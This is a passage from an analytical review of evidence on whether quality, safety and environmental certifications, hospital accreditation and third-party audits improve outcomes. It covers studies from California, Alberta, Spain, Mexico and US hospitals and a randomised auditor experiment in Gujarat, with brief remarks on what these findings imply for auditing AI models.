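Levine and Toffel found that injury rates fell slightly at firms that adopted ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not. This is the most direct firm-level evidence on safety in this literature, but it is weak.

The two measures may differ because the firms mostly avoided less costly injuries. Suppose a firm has nine sprains that cost $1,000 each and one crushed hand that costs $100,000. If it prevents three of the sprains, its injuries fall by 30% but its injury costs fall by less than 3%. Procedures that keep floors clear and tools in their places might have this effect.

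Underreporting could produce the same pattern. A supervisor who wants a clean record can discourage workers from reporting sprains, but a worker with a crushed hand will go to hospital. Reported injuries would then fall while injury costs stayed about the same.

The finding on costs doesn't rule out an effect on serious injuries either, because a comparison of 471 pairs of small firms could easily miss a moderate fall in them. A few severe accidents account for a large part of total injury costs. In the data that Levine and Toffel used to estimate the propensity scores, firms' injury costs averaged about $8,000 a year, but the highest figure was nearly $28 million. Almost two-thirds of the records came from firms with no injuries in the previous two years.

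Injury trends also differed before adoption, which complicates the comparison. Among the 268 pairs with enough earlier data, adopters' injuries had risen by about 16%, while their matches' had fallen by about 4%. Adopters' injury costs had risen by about 25%, while their matches' had fallen by about 4%. Some of this may be chance. The researchers compared the pairs in 21 ways, so one difference as unusual as the one in costs would not be surprising. A second measure of the same changes, which covered more pairs, showed no clear difference.

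If the rise was real, though, the later fall is harder to interpret. Some owners may have decided to get organised after a run of accidents, and injuries would then probably have fallen slightly even without a certificate. But if injuries were rising because the firm was growing faster than its managers could cope with, they might have kept rising without certification, and the comparison would understate the certificate's effect.

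Adopting ISO 9001 probably did not make these firms much more dangerous, and there is some reason to think it prevented a few minor injuries. That would be a side benefit, since the standard is about quality. A workplace safety standard might do more, and the comparisons of firms with safety certificates are better evidence of whether it does.

### When regulators inspect

A quality certificate should at least make people follow their procedures. In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) call this the standard's first-order target and test it at medical device factories. They measured compliance using inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

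FDA inspection results are a better test than audit results, because an FDA inspector doesn't depend on the factory for business and can cause it serious trouble. If certified factories only tidied up for their auditors, there would be no particular reason to expect them to do better than uncertified ones in FDA inspections.

The researchers matched certified plants with uncertified ones and followed both over time. Plants certified early in the standard's spread had significantly better process compliance than their matches, which is evidence against the idea that certification at those plants was only paperwork. This is also consistent with the profit figures, in which firms certified by 1994 seem to have gained the most.

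In both cases, early certifiers may have been a different kind of firm from later ones. When few competitors have a certificate, a plant that wants one probably has its own reasons, such as a manager who believes in documented procedures. Later, plants may apply because their customers insist. So the early plants' results aren't a safe guide to what happens once a certificate becomes standard in an industry, let alone compulsory.

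FDA inspectors, like auditors, read documents, so a plant with excellent records and careless habits might satisfy both, at least for a while. Compliance also doesn't guarantee safety, since a plant can perform every required test and still ship faulty pacemakers. Even so, the finding is about the most direct evidence this research offers on whether certified organisations do what their procedures require.

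### Certificates and injuries in 92 countries

*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) makes a much larger claim about safety. It compares 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and finds that having 1% more ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower rate of occupational injuries. The proposed explanation is that some of the practices that lead to poor products also make work dangerous, so a system that corrects those practices will also reduce injuries. This is plausible, since a badly maintained press can both spoil parts and injure its operator.

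The estimated effect is small, but it can add up to a meaningful reduction in injuries because certificate numbers grew quickly. *Benefits of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 standards*, a literature review, reports at least 1.1 million certificates worldwide by the end of 2010, nearly three times as many as ten years earlier. At the estimated rate, a country whose certificates tripled would have about 4% fewer injuries per worker.

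The estimate may be too large to be an effect on the certified firms themselves. If these firms employ 10% of a country's workers, 1% more certificates would cover another 0.1% of the workforce. Injuries among those workers would have to fall by about 40% to lower the national injury rate by 0.04%, assuming they started at the national average. If certified firms employ only 5% of workers, the fall would have to be 80%. Levine and Toffel found a slight decline in California.

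The rest could come from uncertified firms that copy their certified customers or competitors. A simpler possibility is that economic development brings both certificates and safer work. When people leave farms and mines for factories that export electronics, foreign customers ask for ISO 9001 and the country's injury rate falls, even if no mine or factory becomes safer. Adjusting for income, trade or the size of each industry helps, but national totals still don't show whether injuries fell at certified firms or only at firms that never applied for a certificate.

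The association is stronger in countries where the law protects workers' rights less. The study's explanation is that voluntary certificates can fill gaps left by governments. This is plausible, because a firm has more to learn from an auditor if no labour inspector visits. But countries with weak laws may also record injuries badly, and many of them were changing fast in those twenty years, so a misleading association would also be most likely there.

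### The missing evidence on product quality

ISO 9001 is supposed to help organisations deliver what their customers require, but good comparisons of defects, complaints or product recalls before and after certification are hard to find. None of the studies above uses any of these counts as its outcome. The closest measures are FDA inspections, which concern the process, and the production costs of listed firms, which would fall with fewer defects but also with cheaper materials.

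Corbett and colleagues describe about a dozen earlier studies of how ISO 9000 affects firms, and by their account, none counted defects, recalls or complaints either. Six measured profits, sales or share prices, and most of the others asked managers about their firm's performance or looked at growth. One found signs that certified firms polluted less.

The dozen studies disagreed even about the financial benefits. Studies in Brazil and Spain found no effect on firms' performance, and another Spanish one found only that share prices rose on the day of certification. Corbett and colleagues think they found more benefit because they had many more firms and matched them on past profits. They may be right, but American firms in the 1990s may also have had more to gain from certification than others.

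Convenience probably explains a lot of this. Listed companies have to publish their accounts, but factories keep their defect rates secret. Recalls are public but rare, and they are hard to interpret because a firm that traces faults well may recall more products than one that never notices them. Complaint counts are similarly ambiguous if certification requires the firm to start recording complaints.

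More recent studies do not necessarily measure the product more directly. Ronalter, Bernardo and Romaní (2022), in *Quality and environmental management systems as business tools to enhance ESG performance*, examined firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance in several regions. ESG ratings usually give a lot of weight to published policies. A firm with a formal management system will naturally have more of these, so a higher rating may partly reflect having the system.

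The best comparisons are also rather old. The profit study ends in 1997, the Californian data in about 2005, and the country data in 2012, three years before the release of the edition that most certified firms use today. For safety, the studies' choice of outcomes matters more than their age. A firm can grow, pay well and survive for decades while its products hurt people, particularly if the harm is rare or hard to trace to the firm.

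The table gives the main results, with Levine and Toffel's three groups of outcomes in separate rows because each has a different weakness.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Estimate | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett and colleagues | 554 listed US manufacturers and matches, 1987–97 | Return on assets | 3.9 points higher after three years (2.3 to 9.0 with other matches) | Other changes at the same time; the long-run figure rests on 147 early certifiers |
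| Terlaak and King | US factories followed for eleven years | Growth | Faster after certification, especially where buyers lack information | Improvements that the data miss; buyers who require certificates as routine |
| Levine and Toffel, survival | 1,244 Californian firms, matched | Going out of business | About 95% lower risk per year | Owners who expect to close don't apply |
| Levine and Toffel, growth | 471 matched pairs in California | Sales, employment and pay | Faster growth among survivors | Plans to expand may lead firms to certify |
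| Levine and Toffel, injuries | The same 471 pairs | Injury rate and total injury costs | Slightly lower rate, no fall in costs | A possible run of accidents before adoption; unreported minor injuries |
| Gray and colleagues | Medical device plants, matched and followed over time | Compliance at FDA inspections | Significantly better at early-certified plants | Careful plants may have certified first |
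| *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* | 92 countries, 1993–2012 | Occupational injury rate | 0.04% lower for each 1% more certificates | Economic development; no data on which firms' injuries fell |

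## What comparisons show about injuries, pollution and patient deaths

Some certificates are meant to prevent harm directly, whereas a quality certificate could reduce injuries only as a side benefit. OHSAS 18001 and its successor, ISO 45001, cover workplace safety; ISO 14001 covers environmental management; and hospital accreditation covers patient care. The evidence that certification reduces harm is strongest for workplace injuries, mixed for pollution and weak for patient deaths.

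### Injuries at American workplaces

OHSAS 18001 came out in 1999, and ISO published its replacement in 2018. Both management system standards require employers to identify hazards, assess the risks and check that their precautions work, but not to achieve a particular injury rate. Auditors spend longer at larger and more complex sites, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021).

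The best study of the standard, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), combined certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from individual workplaces. Workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses were more likely to get certified than comparable workplaces with more. Certification then seems to have reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%.

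Few earlier researchers had data this good. In LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a certifier's podcast, the chair of ISO's workplace safety committee described a draft of the study. Ten international certifiers supplied the name, address and certification date of each American workplace they had certified, just over 1,300 in total. The injury data came from a government survey sent to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, which private employers must answer by law. The survey covers single workplaces, which matters because a company with thirty factories may certify only one. If injuries at that factory fell by 20%, the company's total would probably fall by less than 1%.

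The draft also found that each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of a workplace certifying within the next two years, and each lost-time case with 36% lower odds. If the 21% reduction compounds, a workplace with five more injuries or illnesses than an otherwise similar one had about 70% lower odds of certifying. Spence's theory predicts this selection effect if certification costs safe employers less, but it could also arise because managers who care about safety are more likely to want certification.

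In BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, Toffel explains that the researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared the two over several years before and after certification. They focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, less than a quarter of those the certifiers had listed. Many of the others probably had no injury data from the right period, because the survey reaches most workplaces only in some years.

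Matching on past injuries has the same weakness as matching on past profits in the ISO 9001 research. Some of the matched workplaces will have had few injuries only by luck, and when their injuries rise to their usual level, the certified workplaces will look better by comparison. Several years of records reduce this error, since few workplaces stay lucky for long, but may not remove it. Matching also cannot rule out the effects of other changes a workplace made when it applied for certification.

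Changes in reporting could also distort these comparisons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* describes studies that compared the agency's survey with workers' compensation records, case by case. They suggested that each source missed some cases and that both missed others. Certification could have increased or decreased the number of missed cases.

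The results for different kinds of injury are somewhat reassuring. In the draft, cases with time away from work fell by 19%, about as much as the total, whereas minor cases should have fallen the most if supervisors had been discouraging reports. Viswanathan and colleagues also estimate that certification reduced cases of job transfer or restriction by 24%. Those cases would have increased if employers had improved their lost-time figures by giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. There was some evidence that the most severe injuries fell too, but the estimate was imprecise.

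Certifiers have advertised the study with more confidence than it supports. BSI describes it as conclusive proof, and Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) claims that it "eliminates all doubt". According to Bureau Veritas, the certificate data came through the certifiers' own association. That doesn't cast doubt on the injury figures, which employers reported to the government. But all the certificates came from large certifiers that were willing to share their records, and a certificate from a more lenient certifier might do less for safety.

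### A certificate with a rebate

Giving injured workers light duties probably explains part of the apparent benefit of a Canadian safety certificate. Since the mid-1990s, employers in Alberta have been able to earn a Certificate of Recognition by passing an audit of their safety system. Certified employers can get up to 20% off their workers' compensation premiums if they bring their claim costs below a target. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare injury rates at certified firms and matched uncertified firms from 2001 to 2015.

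Certified firms had a 14% lower rate of lost-time injuries, but only a 3% lower rate of disabling injuries, which also include those that put a worker on modified duties. If half of disabling injuries normally involve lost time, certified firms must have had about an 8% higher rate of injuries that led to modified duties. McLeod and colleagues suggest that some of the fall in lost-time injuries came from programmes that bring injured people back to work on such duties. These programmes may be good for the workers, but they don't prevent injuries. The rebate rewards firms for using them anyway, since a worker on modified duties probably costs the insurer less than one at home.

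Results were more encouraging from 2011 to 2015, when certified firms had 21% fewer lost-time injuries and 13% fewer disabling injuries. By then, they were probably preventing some injuries. Manufacturing, trade and transport showed the largest reductions over the whole period, while oil and gas and forestry showed none.

Certification had little or no effect for employers with up to ten workers, who have their own version of the audit. Many of them scored 100%, and their scores were unrelated to their injury rates. Across the whole scheme, though, firms with lower scores had more injuries. *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety* similarly reports that workplaces with more stars in another audit scheme had fewer serious injuries. Buyers might therefore learn more from published scores than from a pass, at least where the audits are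 demanding enough to produce different scores.

McLeod and colleagues think the Alberta audit is good at identifying lower-risk firms, but they caution against concluding that certification caused the reductions. Certified firms may already have had better safety practices that would have lowered their injury rates without certification.

### Fewer violations before the certificate, more sales after it

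A study of large manufacturers gives a better idea of when the improvement happens. In *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) followed 211 listed American firms from two years before their first OHSAS 18001 certificate to two years after. They had no injury records, so they measured safety by violations of safety regulations per 10,000 employees. They compared each firm with an average of about 28 others in the same industry, of similar size and profitability.

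Two years before certification, the certified firms averaged 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. But the comparison groups had about as few violations as the certified firms, so a buyer who already knew that a supplier was large and profitable would have learned little more about its violations from knowing that it was about to certify.

Over the next two years, while the firms prepared for certification, their violation rate improved by an average of 0.21 relative to the comparison groups. In the two years after certification, it improved by only another 0.03. Sales growth did not clearly change during the preparation, but in the first year after certification the typical firm's growth rose by 2.6 percentage points more than its comparison group's. This is what one would expect if procedures improve the work as soon as people adopt them and buyers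 respond only to the certificate.

The safety figures are odd, though. A group of firms that starts with an average of 0.089 violations cannot reduce it by 0.21, so more than half of the relative improvement seems to have come from rising violations in the comparison groups. Certification might have protected certified firms from a general decline in safety. But inspectors record violations only at the sites they visit, so the rise may only reflect more frequent visits to the comparison firms.

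Lo and colleagues also matched firms on profitability when they measured safety, because collecting violation records for every listed firm was too much work. They found no sign that the certified firms were already improving faster in the year before preparation began. Their claim that certification "unequivocally" improves safety is still too strong, because the study counts violations at whole companies, some of which may have certified only one factory.

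In Lo and colleagues' study, the firms that improved most spent heavily on research, employed many people relative to their assets, or kept low inventories. They conclude that a safety system helps more where production is complicated and has little slack. If they are right, an average effect could hide large benefits at some firms and almost none at others.

### Why Spanish results look different

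In Spain, firms in the industries with the highest rates of minor and serious accidents were more likely to say they were certified. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 organisations about accidents over the previous two years. About 45% of building firms said they were certified, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education, where minor accidents were roughly an eighth as common.

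This is consistent with the American finding, because the two studies make different comparisons. Dangerous industries may certify more than safe ones, while the safer firms within each industry certify first. Customers and regulators probably ask builders for safety certificates more often than they ask schools, and a careful builder can get one more easily than a careless one. Comparing certified and uncertified firms across the whole economy would then underestimate how informative the certificate is.

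Certified building firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified ones. Across all industries the figures were 54 and 62, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the certified building firms were also larger, and larger firms in the survey tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

Chance accounts for much of the difference in accident rates between small firms, so even a very effective certificate would explain little of the variation. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is only loosely related to safety, partly because their model explained less than 5% of the variation in accident rates, but that low percentage is weak evidence about whether certification works.

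They also found more deaths at certified firms (0.59 per 1,000 employees) than at uncertified ones (0.05). A few accidents could have produced this gap, because the researchers averaged the rates of individual firms, so one death in a firm of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce the higher figure. Only one of the survey's twelve sectors, which combined mining with some manufacturing, had a statistically significant gap. The figures are therefore weak evidence that certification is dangerous.

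A bigger problem is that many of the "certified" firms probably weren't certified. Firms that reported being certified made up 37% of the sample. Even if nearly all of them were large firms, which the survey deliberately over-represented, this would imply around 30,000 certified firms in Spain. Lo and colleagues report only 56,251 certificates worldwide in 2009. Some managers may have said yes because their firm had some kind of safety system. If so, the "certified" group includes uncertified firms, which would make any real effect of certification hard to see.

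Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, avoided this problem by taking certification dates from Spain's leading certifier and accident records from an insurer. Their sample of 149 firms, covering 2006 to 2009, was much smaller. Firms with more accidents were more likely to certify. After certification, accident rates fell in manufacturing and professional services, but not clearly in construction. The difference between certified and uncertified builders in the national survey may therefore have existed before any of them were certified. Lafuente and Abad think building sites benefit less because the work changes from project to project and subcontractors have competing aims.

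They report that certification reduced the accident rate by 13.75 percentage points, which can't be right as they describe it, because the average rate was only about 11% in construction and lower in the other two sectors. Their estimate that each further year of certification lowers the rate by 0.75 points is more believable. Firms that certify after a run of high accident rates would probably have improved somewhat even without a certificate. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for selection, but with only 32 uncertified firms, they had little data for the correction.

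Smaller studies in other countries are inconclusive. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite one that found fewer accidents after certification at 37 Croatian companies, and others that found no clear benefit at four Colombian petrochemical companies and six companies in Iran. A study of so few companies could easily miss a 20% reduction.

Good evidence on ISO 45001, the standard that employers now use, is still scarce. *Enhancing OSH Performance* compares figures that 100 large organisations published about themselves. Certified organisations reported 2.29 recordable injuries per million hours worked, against 10.4 at uncertified ones. The gap was much smaller for injuries with lost time, at 1.16 against 2.21. So about half of recorded injuries at certified organisations involved lost time, compared with about a fifth at uncertified ones. Certified organisations may be especially good at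 preventing minor injuries, or they may leave more of them out of their reports. The study did not match the organisations by industry or look at their records before certification, so it can't show that the standard made anyone safer.

### Pollution

Studies of ISO 14001 disagree in similar ways. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustment for past emissions and violations. The title refers to the standard's limited enforcement, since outside auditors check certified facilities but the facilities don't have to publish the findings. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, published the same year, found that certified facilities also complied better with the Clean Air Act.

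The evidence is less clear on whether the certificate identifies cleaner factories. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) found that American factories used certification to reassure customers who could not easily observe them, but found no evidence that certified factories performed better environmentally. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) concluded that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner American factories and that they improved further after adopting it.

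The choice of comparison probably explains some of this, as it does for safety. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite their own earlier research on the European Union's environmental management scheme, which found that firms in the most polluting sectors were six times as likely to take part. A certified chemical plant may pollute less than other chemical plants and still pollute far more than an uncertified furniture factory.

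Blackman (2012), in *Does eco-certification boost regulatory compliance in developing countries?*, used records of more than 80,000 facilities in Mexico. Plants that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to get ISO 14001 certification. After matching certified plants with similar uncertified ones, Blackman found no sign that certification reduced later fines. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of symbolic adoption fairly well, since a recently fined plant has reason to want a respectable certificate whether or not it intends to change.

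Fines are a crude measure of pollution, however. A plant could halve its emissions without being fined any less if nobody was inspecting it, or if its fines were for paperwork. Blackman's result therefore doesn't show that certified plants polluted as much as before. But it is evidence against the idea, suggested by the 92-country study of ISO 9001, that voluntary certificates can make up for weak government. American regulators could punish a certified plant that broke its promises, which may partly explain why certification looks more effective in the United States.

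The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison because in its early years it had neither outside audits nor penalties. The American industry's main trade association required its members to follow the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but largely left them to assess themselves. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be members and that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members.

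Later research supports the finding on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. Membership may have reduced the pressure on companies to improve by making them look responsible enough to put off stricter regulation.

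*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by nearly 70%, even though companies' promises were not audited. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while a steady release of toxic gas mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had good reasons to follow the programme's advice on accidents even if nobody checked, but much weaker reasons to follow its advice on emissions.

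### Deaths and readmissions in hospitals

American hospitals can qualify to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, through inspection by a private accreditor or review by a state agency. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using data on more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

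| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in readmissions for medical conditions was statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. If accreditation caused it, about eight in every 1,000 of these patients avoided readmission. The difference in deaths among medical patients, four in 1,000, would be important if it were real. But patients rated state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher, and hospitals accredited by the largest accreditor did no better than those accredited by its smaller competitors.

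Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so this study shows at most how much private accreditation adds to a state review, not whether inspections are useful. It doesn't follow hospitals before and after accreditation, so it can't separate the effect of accreditation from differences between the hospitals that choose it and those that don't. State-reviewed hospitals are often small and rural, and adjusting for such differences may not fully account for them. Accreditation may also matter most while inspectors are in the building, since American hospitals have slightly fewer deaths in those weeks.

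The wider set of 76 studies that Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* gives a similar impression. Accreditation was generally associated with a better safety culture, better results on measures of how staff provide care, and shorter stays. It had no consistent relation to patient satisfaction or readmissions, and the findings on deaths and hospital-acquired infections conflicted. Hospitals seem to get better at the procedures that accreditors examine, but researchers have had much more trouble showing that patients benefit.

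### Where certificates seem to do more

Certification may work better when the standard targets the outcome that researchers measure, but that is clearly not enough. The injury results are reasonably consistent with a benefit. OHSAS 18001 was associated with a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses, while Levine and Toffel found only a slight fall in injury rates after firms adopted ISO 9001. However, the firms and the sources of injury data were very different. Hospital accreditation and ISO 14001 also target the outcomes measured, and their results are less impressive.

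Outside audits probably help too. ISO 14001, which has them, was associated with lower emissions in the United States, while Responsible Care, which lacked them, was associated with higher emissions. But Mexican plants also had outside audits, with no visible effect on fines, and Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents without them. Audits may be most useful when an organisation would otherwise save money by ignoring the standard. They also have to be able to find problems, and an audit that gives most small employers full marks is unlikely to find many.

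| Certificate or programme | Outside audit | Incentive apart from the audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Yes | Lower injury costs | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Alberta's safety certificate | Varies with the employer's size | Rebate for lower claim costs | 14% fewer lost-time injuries, 3% fewer disabling injuries |
| ISO 14001, United States | Yes | Active regulators | Emissions fell more than elsewhere |
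| ISO 14001, Mexico | Yes | Possible relief after a fine | No clear effect on fines |
| Responsible Care, pollution | No | Little direct saving | More pollution than expected |
| Responsible Care, accidents | No | Fewer losses at the company's own plants | Far fewer accidents |

A real benefit is easier to detect in injuries than in patient deaths. Injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 20% fall, and managers can see within a year or two whether their precautions are working. Deaths are even easier to identify, but few patients die because a hospital lacked a procedure that an accreditor would have required. A study could therefore miss a real benefit among the many deaths that no procedure would have prevented.

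Counting also affects what organisations work on. Hohnen and Hasle, in *Making work environment auditable*, found that certified safety systems in Denmark had trouble with complex work environment problems even when they complied with the standard. Certification also changed which topics the systems addressed. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people will neglect whatever is hard to measure. An employer might well reduce falls and cuts by a fifth while giving less attention to problems such as stress, and a study of injury records would show only the improvement.

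## What experiments show about audits and inspections

In the studies compared so far, organisations chose whether to get certified, so none of those studies can fully rule out a selection effect. An experiment can, by randomly assigning who gets audited, or how. The experiments described here test audits and inspections, not certification. Few randomised trials have tested certification itself. In one, published in 2003, South African public hospitals that joined an accreditation programme met many more of its standards about two years later, but independent measures of their quality hardly improved.

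Experiments on audits are still relevant to certificates because a certificate informs buyers only if the auditor reports accurately, and because expecting an inspection may change how an organisation behaves.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the rules.

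The scheme's rules guarded against conflicts of interest at least as carefully as ISO's rules for certifiers do. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

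Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system during 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities to the new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
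| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a fixed fee averaging 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the measurements without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee depends on how closely the auditor's readings match the colleges' |

In that second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee the same.

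Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the usual system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with a fifth of the colleges' readings. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

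Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit in the usual system, compared with about 5% in the new system.

Many of the audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on accreditation to keep certifiers honest, because an accreditation body checking one of these firms for competence would have been examining people who could measure pollution properly and did so when it was in their interest.

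### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the usual one. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

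Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and a plant that discharges ten times the permitted amount can halve its pollution and still be at five times the limit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little.

The dirtiest plants probably responded because the regulator treated them most harshly. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit therefore posed a serious risk to the worst polluters but little risk to the rest. The equivalent in certification would be certifiers withdrawing certificates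 or buyers dropping suppliers who lose them. If neither ever happens, more honest audits might not make anyone safer.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants in the usual system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings roughly halves the estimated fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

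### Why nobody can rank the four changes

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made the auditors honest, which matters because some are much easier to copy than others. Every plant in the new system got all four, so no group had, say, random assignment without repeat measurements. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups, with only about 30 of the 473 plants in each.

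The changes probably also depended on each other. A higher fee does little if the auditor can keep it and also take a bribe. Repeat measurements deter lying less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment stops plants from choosing lenient auditors, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover laboratory tests may still invent the results.

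The timing suggests that the reward for accuracy helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, and the researchers had just used the auditors' first-year readings to show them how the scoring worked. Seeing their own scores might have made them more careful even without the money.

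Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements improved reporting. When the colleges started checking plants in the usual system, which the auditors had not expected, audit firms whose clients had recently been checked reported more accurately at other plants in that system.

A scheme that assigned AI assessors centrally but let developers negotiate the fee, or never repeated any of the tests, would copy only part of a package that Duflo and colleagues tested as a whole. It might still work, but the Gujarat results would be weak evidence that it would.

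The package also depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. An engineering college can sample the same pipe ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. There is no equally clear check on an auditor's opinion that staff understand the quality policy. AI evaluation is probably somewhere in between. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but would find it much harder to check whether the first team had looked hard enough for failures that no existing test covers.

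### What changes when only the payer does

Evidence from factory audits gives some idea of how much it matters who pays for an audit, without the other changes. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether the factories met international buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

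Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so a factory that was always bad could not distort the results. The company chose auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so it is unlikely that the best auditors went to a factory just when its conditions were worst. The study was therefore better than a simple comparison of audits, although it was not an experiment.

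The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Other things being equal, the number was:

- 0.6 lower when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- 0.3 lower when someone on the team had audited the factory before;
- about one higher when the most highly trained auditor had taken nine of the company's courses instead of two;
- 0.35 higher for teams of women, and nearly 0.5 higher for mixed teams, than for teams of men.

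A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. Longer-serving auditors recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory paid, which looks small next to the result in Gujarat, where the new system removed four-fifths of the false reports. The two figures measure different things, but the settings may also explain some of the gap. Buyers nearly always decided which factories the company would audit, even when the factory paid, so the company had reason to keep the buyers' trust. A Gujarati audit firm, by contrast, depended entirely on the plants. ISO certification is more like Gujarat in this respect, because the applicant chooses and pays the certifier. Short and colleagues also cite other research that found auditors more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services.

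Nobody repeated the audits at these factories to check the results, so the teams that recorded more violations may have been fussier rather than more accurate. A factory's fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer violations than its first, which could mean either that conditions had improved or that managers had learned what auditors look at.

### More inspections, chosen at random

During the audit experiment, the same researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator's own inspectors, who don't depend on the plants for business. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly.

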